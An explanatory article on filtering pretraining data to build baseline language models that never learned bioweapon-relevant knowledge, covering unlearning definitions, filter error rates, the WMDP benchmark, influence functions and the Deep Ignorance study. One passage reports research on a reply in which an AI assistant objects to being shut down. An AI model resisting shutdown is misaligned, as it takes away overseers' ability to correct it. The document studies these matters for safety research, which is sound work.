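# Deciding what training data to withhold when the target is a capability

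## The never-exposed baseline and the data it must not have seen

A never-exposed baseline is a language model trained from scratch without the data relevant to some target. Researchers use it as a reference for how a model behaves when it lacks that knowledge. The target may be a named dataset, such as one author's books, or a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A capability is the harder target because researchers have no list of the documents that produce it.

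Bad answers on a test are weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of dangerous knowledge, since a model can refuse a question or garble its reply while the knowledge stays in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The evidence is stronger if the model behaves like a baseline model that never trained on the material, guessing correctly at the same rate and learning the subject just as slowly when someone tries to teach it. This comparison requires that the baseline really lack the knowledge, which depends on what text someone chose to withhold from its training.

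Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model works through a very large collection of text, called a corpus, and adjusts its weights to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes corpora that include all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites, and so contain a great deal of specialised material. A corpus consists of documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and code files. Software splits each document into tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model predicts.

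No team can read a corpus of that size, so researchers use a classifier filter to withhold part of it. The filter scores each piece of text by how likely it is to be of the unwanted kind and withholds everything above a certain score. Cruder filters look only for words on a blocklist.

### The formal case: a forget set that someone has already specified

The clearest version of the never-exposed baseline comes from machine unlearning, a field that grew up around privacy law. If a person asks a company to delete their data after it has trained a model on that data, deleting the file doesn't change the model. Let D be the full training corpus, F the forget set (the part of D that has to be removed) and A the training algorithm. The existing model is A(D). The reference model is A(D \ F), trained from scratch on everything in D except F. The field calls this retrained model the "gold standard",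 a phrase that *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps in quotation marks for reasons discussed below.

Retraining costs a great deal, so researchers look for a cheaper procedure U that takes the existing model and edits it. They then need a way to say how close the edited model comes to A(D \ F). Comparing two sets of weights directly won't do, because training is random: the starting weights and the order of the examples change from run to run, and A(D \ F) is therefore a distribution over possible models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard definition, which goes back to work by Neel and colleagues in 2021. The procedure U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every corpus D, every forget set F and every set R of possible models,

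Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

and

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] + δ.

In other words, the edited model may have any given property, such as answering more than 40 of a particular set of 100 questions correctly, slightly more or less often than a retrained model would, but only within a factor of e^ε plus an allowance of δ. For example, if ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and 20% of retrained models have the property, the edited model must have it with a probability between about 17% and 23%. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

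Nobody can check every possible R, so researchers sample. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers without one class of images, changing only the random seed, and used the spread among the ten as the range of normal variation for a model that never saw the class. The internal representations of several "unlearned" models fell outside that range, although their accuracy on the forgotten class was close to zero. A model outside the range is detectably different from a retrained one, but falling inside it doesn't prove that a model is equivalent, because another measure might still reveal a difference. Ten runs are affordable for small image classifiers, but Bogen and colleagues note that even one is often prohibitively expensive for the largest generative models. One run would also provide only a single sample from the distribution that the definition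 refers to.

### A retrained model may still know the answer

The definition of A(D \ F) does not require the model to fail on questions about F. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of shapes, in which the forget set holds two circles and a star. The retrained model still gets the two circles right because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain.

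The same paper measures the difference with a training example's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gives the example its dataset label after training on all of D, minus that probability after training on D without the example. An image of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score because no model would predict "chair" unless it had trained on that mistake. An ordinary cat image scores near zero because a model is about as likely to label it "cat" either way. Retraining without F removes only what depended on having trained on F, which may be nothing for ordinary examples.

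A text model trained without F can still learn a fact in F, either because another document in the corpus states it or because the model works it out from related material. As an example of the second case, Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman and still end up with a model that produces something very like him. They distrust the phrase "gold standard" for retraining because removing data from the training set doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce similar content.

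For a deletion request, it is not a defect if the retrained model still answers some questions about F. If it answers 30% of them, a properly edited model should do the same, and driving the score to zero would overshoot. When the target is a capability, evaluators need to distinguish answers that come from surviving copies from those the model derives from permitted data. A surviving copy of a dangerous protocol is a filtering mistake that a better filter would fix. If the model derives the answer from permitted chemistry, that chemistry is enough to produce it, and improving the filter won't help unless someone decides to withhold the chemistry too.

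### What goes missing when the request names only a capability

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified F because, they argue, F defines both the task and the standard for judging it. Many requests called unlearning start instead from a policy about what a model should say. "Forget how to help with bomb-making", one of their examples, could cover only step-by-step instructions for a weapon or also the broadly relevant chemistry. "Forget Stephen King" could mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. For such goals they want other terms (suppression, editing, alignment) and other baselines.

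If F is "the ability to help build a bomb", D \ F is meaningless, because one cannot subtract an ability from a set of documents. Without D \ F there is no A(D \ F), the term in both inequalities that the edited model was supposed to match. Bogen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a legal perspective, because removal works on discrete pieces of data before training, and "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is not one.

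Triantafillou and colleagues also want two terms, but they assign them the other way round. They call deleting a given F "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept. Their reference for unlearning is a model retrained without S-full, the complete set of training examples that capture the behaviour. The researcher usually has only a sample of S-full, and they concede that in practice nobody may be able to specify the full set. They exclude general capabilities such as edge detection, which may arise from many different examples and have no natural subset to remove. Despite the different vocabulary, both papers define the reference model in terms of a set of documents, and neither has a method for deriving that set from the name of a capability.

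Dangerous knowledge falls between these cases. It is less diffuse than edge detection but lacks the ready-made label that a class of images has. The work of Yoon and colleagues does not rule out a never-exposed baseline for a capability. Researchers can write a rule, run it over the corpus D, withhold the definite subset it selects, and train a model on the rest. But D does not determine which rule to use, and several withheld sets can fit one capability equally well, for reasons given in the next section. The baseline is therefore evidence about a model that never trained on the data the chosen rule selected. Showing that this model lacks the capability requires a separate argument.

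### Four choices that stand in for the missing set

Anyone building such a baseline has to decide what a deletion request would have specified. The most consequential choice is the boundary, the rule for what belongs in the withheld set. It might be "instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible", "virology", or "anything that an expert would flag". Even for the same target, people can draw the boundary in quite different ways. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) compares forget sets produced by expert curation, keywords and automatic filtering for the same biosecurity and cybersecurity tasks.

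Researchers cannot sort a billion documents by hand, so they use a classifier to approximate the written boundary. They must also choose a filter threshold, the score above which text goes into the withheld set. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter, so it catches more of the target text but also withholds more harmless text.

Researchers must also choose how much text to remove at a time. If a long review article on influenza has one concerning paragraph, they can withhold the article, the paragraph, or only the tokens that carry the dangerous content. Removing whole documents is the coarsest option. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens.

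The last choice, which is easy to overlook, is what to put in place of the withheld text. The formal definition puts nothing there, so D \ F is smaller than D. That hardly matters when F is one person's records, but if the filter removes a tenth of the corpus, the baseline must train for less time, repeat text, or train on fresh text. A baseline with less training is slightly worse at everything, so part of its weakness on the target capability has nothing to do with the withheld text. Fresh text on neighbouring subjects has the opposite effect, since it may help the model infer what the filter removed. Yoon and colleagues ask for a reference model with matched training settings and a clear account of what it approximates, and that account should cover the replacement text.

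### Counting a filter's mistakes

Three standard numbers describe how well a filter follows its boundary. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the filter withholds. Precision is the share of the withheld documents that are in fact relevant. F1 combines them into one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In an invented example, a filter with 98% recall and 50% precision screens a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant to the target. It withholds 9,800 of the relevant documents and misses 200. Since only half of what it withholds is relevant, it also withholds 9,800 benign documents, for a total of 19,600. Its F1 is about 0.66.

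The 200 missed documents are the residual exposure, meaning the target-relevant text that the baseline still trained on. Relevant documents have gone from one in 100 to about one in 4,900, but "never-exposed" is still an approximation. How good an approximation it is depends on which 200 got through, and recall doesn't measure that because it counts every document equally. A model may learn very little from 200 news items that mention a pathogen by name and a lot from a handful of laboratory manuals.

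The 9,800 benign documents are the over-removal. They make up only 1% of the 990,000 benign documents in the corpus, but they are concentrated in material close to the target, because a filter for dangerous virology misfires on vaccine studies and textbooks on infectious disease. If the corpus holds 40,000 such legitimate documents and all the errors fall among them, the baseline loses nearly a quarter of the benign virology it was supposed to keep, and becomes poor at virology in general. A model under study that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would then differ from the baseline because it kept more benign knowledge, not because it was more dangerous.

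F1 is a poor guide here because it gives the two errors equal weight. If the figures were swapped, with recall at 50% and precision at 98%, F1 would still be 0.66. That filter would withhold about 5,100 documents, only some 100 of them benign, but it would leave 5,000 relevant ones in the corpus, so a model trained on that corpus would not be a never-exposed baseline. All three figures also depend on the rule that defines which documents are relevant. A filter can have perfect recall under a narrow rule and still pass thousands of documents that a wider rule would have caught.

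### WMDP, MMLU and the 25% line

To check whether a baseline lacks a dangerous capability, researchers need a test they can run and publish without spreading the danger. They use a proxy benchmark, a set of harmless questions that stands in for the capability. The usual one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions written by experts on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The number of questions is 3,668 in the conference version of the paper and 4,157 in a preprint version.

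Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red bands. Green is ordinary science, such as the function of mitochondria, and red is the dangerous material itself, such as a recipe for smallpox. WMDP draws on the yellow band between them, which includes expert-level virology. Li and colleagues expect a model's knowledge of yellow material to track its knowledge of red material, because the yellow band covers the precursors, neighbours and components of the red. They had withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after an unlearning treatment. This is only modest support, since it comes from two models and one treatment. Li and colleagues also caution that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score may still be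 unable to put the pieces together into a working plan.

A test for over-removal has to cover everything outside the target capability. MMLU, the benchmark from Hendrycks and colleagues' 2020 paper, has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The average over all 57 can hide a loss in a few subjects, so scores in those nearest the target (college biology, virology) are a better measure of adjacent benign knowledge.

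A model that guesses blindly gets 25% right on average on both benchmarks, but the fewer questions there are, the further a score must be from 25% to be distinguishable from guessing. Over 3,668 questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so 30% is clearly better than guessing. Over 100 questions, the minimum for an MMLU subject, the standard deviation is 4.3 points, so 30% could easily be luck.

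A score of 25% on WMDP, which is chance, doesn't prove that a model never saw the relevant data. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with up to 13 billion parameters scored at chance on MMLU, even though OpenAI had pretrained them on massive collections of text. These models had been exposed to relevant material but hadn't learned enough from it to score higher. A never-exposed baseline's score of 25% is therefore evidence about the filter only if a model of the same size and design, trained on the unfiltered corpus, scored well above chance.

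## Why a capability does not pick out one set of documents

Withholding any of several different sets of documents can leave a model without the target capability. The resulting models will all fail the same test, but they may differ in what else they know, so the choice of set affects what researchers can learn from a never-exposed baseline.

### A capability as a function of the corpus

The formalisation below extends the notation for retraining and is not a published definition. Fix a training algorithm A and a test for the target capability, and let c(S) be the average score on that test of models trained from scratch on a corpus S. Then c is a function from corpora to scores, and many corpora can have the same score, just as many pairs of numbers have the same sum. A withheld set W is sufficient if

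c(D \ W) ≤ t,

where t is a level the researcher chooses, such as 26% on a test where guessing gives 25%.

Withholding the whole corpus is sufficient, because an untrained model can only guess. Withholding nearly all the English text is also sufficient, because the model then couldn't read the questions. Sufficiency therefore doesn't determine W, so the researcher also needs to preserve as much benign ability as possible. If b(S) is the average score on tests of everything the model ought to keep, the task is to find the W that maximizes b(D \ W) while keeping c(D \ W) at or below t.

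This problem may have one solution or several that tie, but the answer depends on the inputs. If t rises from 26% to 35%, some mid-level virology can go back into the corpus. Performance on a test that requires an experimental plan may depend on laboratory troubleshooting advice that is irrelevant to a multiple-choice test. If b includes a virology exam, the best W leaves the virology textbooks in the corpus. Withholding all of virology barely lowers performance on b when it covers only general knowledge. The training algorithm also matters, since a larger model may learn something from the remaining text that a smaller one could not. Two teams can therefore start from the same phrase, "help with biological weapons", make different choices about these inputs and correctly withhold different sets of documents.

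Nobody can find the best set of documents to withhold by trying every possible set. Even a corpus of 30 documents has more than a billion subsets, and each would need its own training run. In practice, a filter is an informed guess at a good set.

The closest published formalisation concerns distributions of data instead of capabilities. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, start with samples from an unwanted domain, with distribution p₁, and samples from a domain to keep, with distribution p₂. They look for the smallest set of points whose removal leaves a distribution p that is far from p₁ and close to p₂. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), which is roughly how much extra surprise someone meets per example if they expect data from p and receive data from q. The two requirements are

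KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε,

where α is the amount of removal and ε is the tolerated damage to the domain worth keeping. For bell-curve distributions with the same spread, they prove that the least possible damage is

ε = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁‖p₂).

If the two domains are 4 units apart, a removal level of 4 does no damage, because the edited data can match p₂. A level of 9 does 1 unit of damage and a level of 16 does 4. If the domains are only 1 unit apart, a level of 9 does 4 units of damage instead of 1. Removal does more damage when the unwanted text resembles the text worth keeping, as dangerous virology usually resembles ordinary virology.

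*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) replaces the divergence with a hypothesis test, which measures how often an observer would err when distinguishing the edited data from data in each domain. Even with both thresholds fixed, many edited distributions can satisfy them. The paper also assumes that the two sets of samples come from "some upstream process", so someone has already drawn the boundary between the domains. Distance between distributions is only a rough guide to capability, because a chemistry textbook may look nothing like a weapons manual and still supply a step that the manual leaves out.

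### Three documents and two baselines

Two different withheld sets can work equally well. Suppose a task requires facts A and B. Documents 1 and 2 each contain A, document 3 contains B, and the model has no other way to learn either fact. Withholding either document 3 or both documents 1 and 2 would then keep the model from learning a fact it needs for the task.

| Withheld | What the baseline can learn | Can it do the task? |
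|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and B | Yes |
| Document 1 | A and B | Yes |
| Document 2 | A and B | Yes |
| Documents 1 and 2 | B only | No |
| Document 3 | A only | No |
| All three | Neither | No |

Withholding either {1, 2} or {3} is enough to remove the capability, and neither set contains a document that could safely be returned to the training data. The two baselines get the same score on the task, but one has learned B and the other has learned A. Someone who wanted to restore the capability would have to train them on different things.

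The second criterion can break the tie in either direction, depending on what else the documents contain. If document 3 is a textbook page that a dozen harmless subjects build on, and documents 1 and 2 are copies of one obscure recipe, then {1, 2} is the better choice, although a researcher who only wants to delete as few documents as possible would choose {3}.

A minimal solution is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any document were dropped from it. One way to avoid choosing between minimal solutions is to withhold every document that belongs to any of them. This rule gives a unique answer once c and t are fixed, which here is all three documents. In a real corpus it would withhold far too much, because some minimal solutions consist of ordinary English text that the model needs in order to read the question. Withholding only the documents that all minimal solutions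 share would mean withholding nothing here, since {1, 2} and {3} have no document in common.

The number of solutions grows quickly if there are several ways to do the task. Suppose there are r recipes, each of which needs k facts that no other recipe uses. The baseline has to lack at least one fact from every recipe, and there are k^r ways to choose one from each. Three recipes with five facts each give 125 minimal solutions. This is a simplification, because real models learn gradually and often need to see a fact several times, so removing document 1 alone might lower a real model's score a little. But as long as the corpus repeats facts and contains more than one way to reach an answer, there will be several sets of documents to choose from.

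The example also shows why researchers can't find the set to withhold by testing documents one at a time. Removing only document 1 or only document 2 changes nothing, so a ranking by individual effect gives both a score of zero and puts document 3 at the top. It finds {3} but never {1, 2}. If a fourth document also contained B, all four would score zero even though the model learned the task entirely from them. Adding up the scores doesn't help, because the scores of documents 1 and 2 sum to zero, yet removing both would eliminate the model's ability to do the task. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that summed document scores do not equal the effect of a group.

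### Examples of a behaviour do not fix its extent

A researcher might try to specify the capability by giving a few dozen dangerous documents as examples and asking for everything of that kind. Triantafillou and colleagues, who call this task unlearning to distinguish it from untraining, acknowledge that a partial set of examples doesn't uniquely specify the behaviour behind it. Ten protocols for growing viruses could be examples of virology, laboratory protocols, or dangerous virology, and each reading leads to a different baseline.

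A method can remove the influence of specific documents without removing the capability they support. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms built for untraining failed catastrophically when researchers had identified only part of the corrupted data. Passing a membership inference attack, which tests whether a given example was in the training data, can be misleading for the same reason. A model may pass on every document in the forget set and still have learned the subject from other documents.

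Their reference model for unlearning, retrained without the full set of examples, works well for targets such as toxic language, which a single comment can display. In the three-document example, however, no document shows anyone performing the task, because each contains only one of the facts. The full set is therefore empty if it means documents that demonstrate the capability. If it instead means documents that contribute to the capability, it contains all three, which is more than have to be removed to produce a baseline.

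Image classification provides a clearer case of one set of examples supporting two targets. In *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 class labels grouped into broader superclasses. They kept the images labelled "boy" and "girl" as the forgetting data but varied the target concept, which changed the correct reference model. The retrained reference model still trains on images of men, women and babies if the target is boys and girls, but on none of these if the target is people.

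Two standard unlearning methods came close to the retrained model only when the target matched the labels. When the target was "people", the model could still recognise people outside the boy and girl classes. When the model had learned only the superclasses and the target was just boys and girls, the methods also made it worse at recognising other people. The experiment could measure these errors because CIFAR-100 has a fixed list of which classes count as people, but no corpus comes with a similar list for "help with biological weapons".

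Researchers can build such a list, but they still have to decide what belongs on it. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France. Someone must decide whether it should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. One could map facts and their consequences in a knowledge graph and remove everything within some distance of the target, but they point out that the training data doesn't determine how far the removal should spread.

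### A parallel from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2008), Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman questioned whether studies of body mass index and mortality could be used to estimate how many deaths reducing obesity would prevent. People can lose weight through exercise, diet or surgery, and these may affect mortality differently even if they lower body mass index to the same value. "The effect of obesity" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the intervention.

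The phrase "the model without the capability" is ambiguous in the same way, because withholding {1, 2} and withholding {3} lower the task score to the same level but affect the model's other knowledge differently.

One reply is that every intervention is somewhat vague, so vagueness alone can't disqualify a causal question. "Exercise" doesn't specify how much or what kind, and even "an hour's running a day" doesn't specify the time of day. In *Does Water Kill?* (2016), Hernán asked only that interventions be sufficiently well defined, meaning that experts see no remaining ambiguity that would matter to the outcome. A baseline can meet that standard if its developers publish all the choices behind it, from the written rule to the replacement text, so that other researchers know which intervention the developers carried out. This makes the comparison usable, but it doesn't make the intervention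 the right one, just as a careful trial of surgery doesn't show what exercise does.

### Five kinds of boundary

Researchers can base a boundary on a topic, a written definition of harm, a source or category label, similarity to the papers behind a benchmark, or measured influence on the capability. To see how these differ, imagine that the target capability is helping someone grow a dangerous virus and that the corpus contains four documents:

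- a vaccine paper that describes how a team weakened a virus and grew it in cells
- a news report about an outbreak, which names the virus but gives no technical detail
- a chemistry textbook that teaches students to prepare solutions of a given concentration
- a forum answer that explains why a student's cell cultures keep dying, without mentioning viruses

The table gives the likely decision for each document under an example of each kind of boundary.

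| Boundary | Vaccine paper | News report | Chemistry textbook | Forum answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: text about viruses | Withhold | Withhold | Keep | Keep |
| Definition of harm: text that gives practical help with a biological weapon | Unclear | Keep | Keep | Unclear |
| Label: journal articles filed under microbiology | Withhold | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Similarity: text resembling a biosecurity benchmark's source papers | Withhold | Keep | Keep | Unclear |
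| Influence: text that most raises the benchmark score | Unknown until measured | Unknown until measured | Unknown until measured | Unknown until measured |

A topic is the easiest boundary to explain, and readers will mostly agree on what falls inside it. But a topic filter makes mistakes in both directions: it can withhold a news report that teaches nobody to grow a virus and keep a forum answer that might help someone do it.

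A definition of harm is closer to what evaluators care about, but people have to interpret it. The vaccine paper has a benign purpose but contains steps that someone could misuse. Whether it gives "practical help with a biological weapon" depends on whether the rule concerns a text's purpose or its possible uses. Two careful readers could therefore disagree, and a classifier trained on their decisions would learn a mixture of the two interpretations.

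When documents are withheld by label, anyone with the same catalogue can reproduce the withheld set exactly, but the same knowledge also appears under other labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an early case from 2019 in which OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents. Some of them contained short stretches of French, and the model learned some French from them. A "no French" baseline that relied on each document's language label would still have been exposed to some French, and the catalogue would not have shown it.

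Filtering out documents similar to a benchmark's source papers takes little compute and is very likely to lower the benchmark score. But when the filter looks for the content of the test, a low score shows that the filter found that content, and the model may still have related knowledge that the test doesn't cover. Matlin and colleagues note that a benchmark score samples one facet of a capability and doesn't define it. A researcher who selects documents this way needs a second test built from different material.

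The first four boundaries sort documents by content or origin, while influence sorts them by their effect on the trained model, which is closer to the definition of c. This makes influence attractive in principle, and there is good evidence that a document's content does not always predict its effect.

### Text that contains an answer and text that teaches a skill

The direct way to find a document's effect is to remove it, retrain and compare, which is out of the question for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method up to models with 52 billion parameters. For a model with weights θ, the influence of a document z on some measured quantity f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, is

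I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here L(z, θ) is the model's prediction error on z, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction of weight change that increases that error. The minus sign reverses the direction because training reduces error. The matrix H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts the direction into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The gradient ∇f then converts that movement into a change in f. A large positive score means that counting z slightly more in training would make the answer more likely.

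Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many training sequences, and that the influential text changed with the size of the model. In one test, they studied a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences included a scene from a novel about a lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. These shared few words with the reply but had a related theme. A keyword filter for this behaviour would miss much of what influenced the larger model.

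Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) show the difference between containing an answer and improving an ability more clearly in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they took 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on the model's answers. Then they checked whether the answer to each question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for that question.

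For the smaller model, the 500 highest-ranked documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they contained the answer to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of a random part of the sample found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. Text that showed how to do the calculation ranked highly instead. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others.

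If a researcher wanted a baseline model that couldn't calculate slopes and withheld every document containing the answer to a test question, the documents that taught the method would stay in the corpus. The model would probably still pass the test. The same could happen with a dangerous capability to the extent that it depends on procedure. Material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was ten times more common in the top portions of the mathematical rankings than in the corpus as a whole, which is some reason to take the forum answer in the earlier example seriously.

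This evidence carries over only to a limited extent, because Ruis and colleagues tested simple mathematics, not laboratory work, and searched only a sample of the pretraining data. They acknowledge that the most influential documents for reasoning could be rare ones that the sample missed, though they think this is unlikely. A question about an obscure property of a pathogen may be more like their factual questions, in which case filtering out text that contains the answer is more likely to work.

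### What happens when researchers filter by influence

If influence tracks the capability more closely than content does, an obvious plan is to rank the corpus by influence, withhold the highest-ranked data and train a baseline on the rest. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried this with toxic language in *IF-GUIDE*. They scored the training data by its influence on toxic completions, removed between 1% and 50% of the most influential examples, and retrained Pythia-160M, a small open model, from scratch each time.

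Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. According to Matlin and colleagues, removing half the data reduced it by 33%, but perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) got 21% worse. They attribute the poor result to the scoring, which ranked some documents highly because they contained toxic passages, but others because they shared common function words with the toxic completions or had a few unusual tokens in otherwise benign text.

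Coalson and colleagues got much better results by scoring individual tokens instead of whole documents. They subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic completions from its influence on toxic ones, looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, and penalised the model during pretraining for learning from the roughly 2% of tokens they selected. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters. This suggests that the earlier failure came partly from scoring whole documents, not from using influence. But the model still processes the selected tokens and is trained against them, so it isn't a baseline that was never exposed to them. Toxicity is also a style of writing found all over the web, and results for a narrow technical subject could be better or worse.

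*Concept Influence* (2026) groups the data differently, by the concepts that a model represents internally. It scores these concepts and filters out the training examples associated with the most influential ones. In experiments on fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that follows pretraining, this changed an "evil" trait more than filtering by standard influence scores did. This grouping could help with the three-document problem, since filtering would remove documents 1 and 2 together if the model associated both with the same concept. But it shares some of the difficulty of grouping by topic, because a concept can include benign examples along with harmful ones.

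Influence scores also measure a slightly different effect from the one a baseline measures. Influence functions estimate the effect of a very small change in a document's weight, whereas a baseline involves removing a large body of text at once and usually replacing it with other text. Matlin and colleagues distinguish the effects of reweighting a document, removing it and replacing one data mixture with another, and they warn that an estimate of one doesn't support conclusions about the others. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match the results of retraining poorly in neural networks. They expect the method to miss larger reorganisations, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the model. Withholding a tenth of a corpus could well change which circuits form.

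Computation is a further obstacle. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking an entire pretraining corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they used a sample. A small model would take less computation to analyse, but a researcher who wants to know which documents teach a model to answer hard virology questions needs a model that can answer them, and a small one may not be able to. Matlin and colleagues note that attribution has little signal to use when accuracy is close to chance.

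## Biothreat-related biology filtered at several levels of strictness

Ranking a whole corpus by influence takes too much compute, but sorting it by content takes little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) sorted training text by whether it contained biology relevant to biological weapons. They trained one model on unfiltered text and several others on text filtered at different levels of strictness. All the models have the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them shows how a baseline model that never saw the withheld text changes when the filter removes more or less.

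The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a way to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo this with a little more training. If the model never learned the subject, the user has to teach the model that subject from the beginning.

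They defined the target capability as the knowledge needed to answer the biology questions in WMDP, the proxy benchmark, and called it "biothreat proxy knowledge". This is narrower than "help with biological weapons".

### One corpus and several baselines

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a short final stage of pretraining in which developers use higher-quality and more specialised text. Half of this was web text not used in the first stage. The rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of instructions with replies.

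O'Brien and colleagues added extra science to the annealing stage so that the unfiltered model would score high enough on WMDP for a drop to be visible. They trained that model just far enough to pass 50% on the WMDP biology questions and used the rest of their compute on filtered versions. The unfiltered model scored 53%, while six other open models of roughly similar size, most of which had trained on far more text, scored between 61% and 72%. The results therefore show the effect of filtering on a model that would otherwise have known only a moderate amount of this biology.

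The team made up for the withheld text by letting the filtered models go slightly beyond one full pass through the remaining data, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. When they used the looser filter in the annealing stage, they also added documents that the filter's first step had flagged and its second had cleared, to keep the share of science about the same. The baselines therefore differ slightly in both their withheld and replacement text.

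### Turning expert-selected papers into a filter

The filter starts from the forget set that Li and colleagues compiled for WMDP, 24,453 scientific papers containing the proxy knowledge. A companion set has 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the forget-set papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, and prompted it to extract technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing. In a second pass, Llama classified each term by whether it was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the forget set, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. This threshold is lenient, since it admits terms that occur more often in general biology than in the forget set.

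The blocklist flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. The strictest filter withholds every flagged document. The looser filters pass flagged documents to a classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues made by training ModernBERT, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled examples. The classifier scores a long document in chunks and withholds the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

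Nearly all the expert-selected papers are scientific articles, but the web also contains news, lectures and exam questions. To cover these in the filter's training data, the team used a language model to rewrite papers in other formats and had Llama label about 75,000 web documents. They instructed Llama to count borderline text as target text and to favor the same label for technical text about COVID-19. The team redacted the list of criteria from the published instructions as a precaution, and also kept the withheld documents private. Other researchers can study how the filtering affected the models, but they can't read the full rule or inspect everything it removed.

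### How much text each filter withholds

The table shows how much of the annealing data each filter withholds. The document counts are the published percentages multiplied by the stage's total of about 89 million documents.

| Filter | Share of annealing documents withheld | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Blocklist, then classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
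| Blocklist, then classifier at a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

The difference is larger in the first stage of pretraining. The blocklist alone withholds 8.42% of the web documents, or about 34.5 million, while the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 withholds 0.94%, or about 3.9 million. The blocklist withholds about nine times as many documents, although both filters have the same target and start from the same papers.

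The withheld sets are nested because the classifier only scores documents that the blocklist has already flagged. The two stricter filters withhold everything the loosest one does. This makes the comparison simpler than one between two separately drawn boundaries, but it also means that every filter misses what the blocklist misses, so a document with fewer than two blocked terms stays in the corpus at every level of strictness.

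O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so a document was withheld if the classifier gave any part of it at least a 1.05% probability of being target text. They chose this low value to miss less target text, accepting that it might remove too much, and it withheld about 5% of the annealing documents. That is more than twice as much annealing data as a threshold of 0.5 would withhold, and the choice between the two values doesn't follow from the definition of the capability.

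### What the 98% recall figure measures

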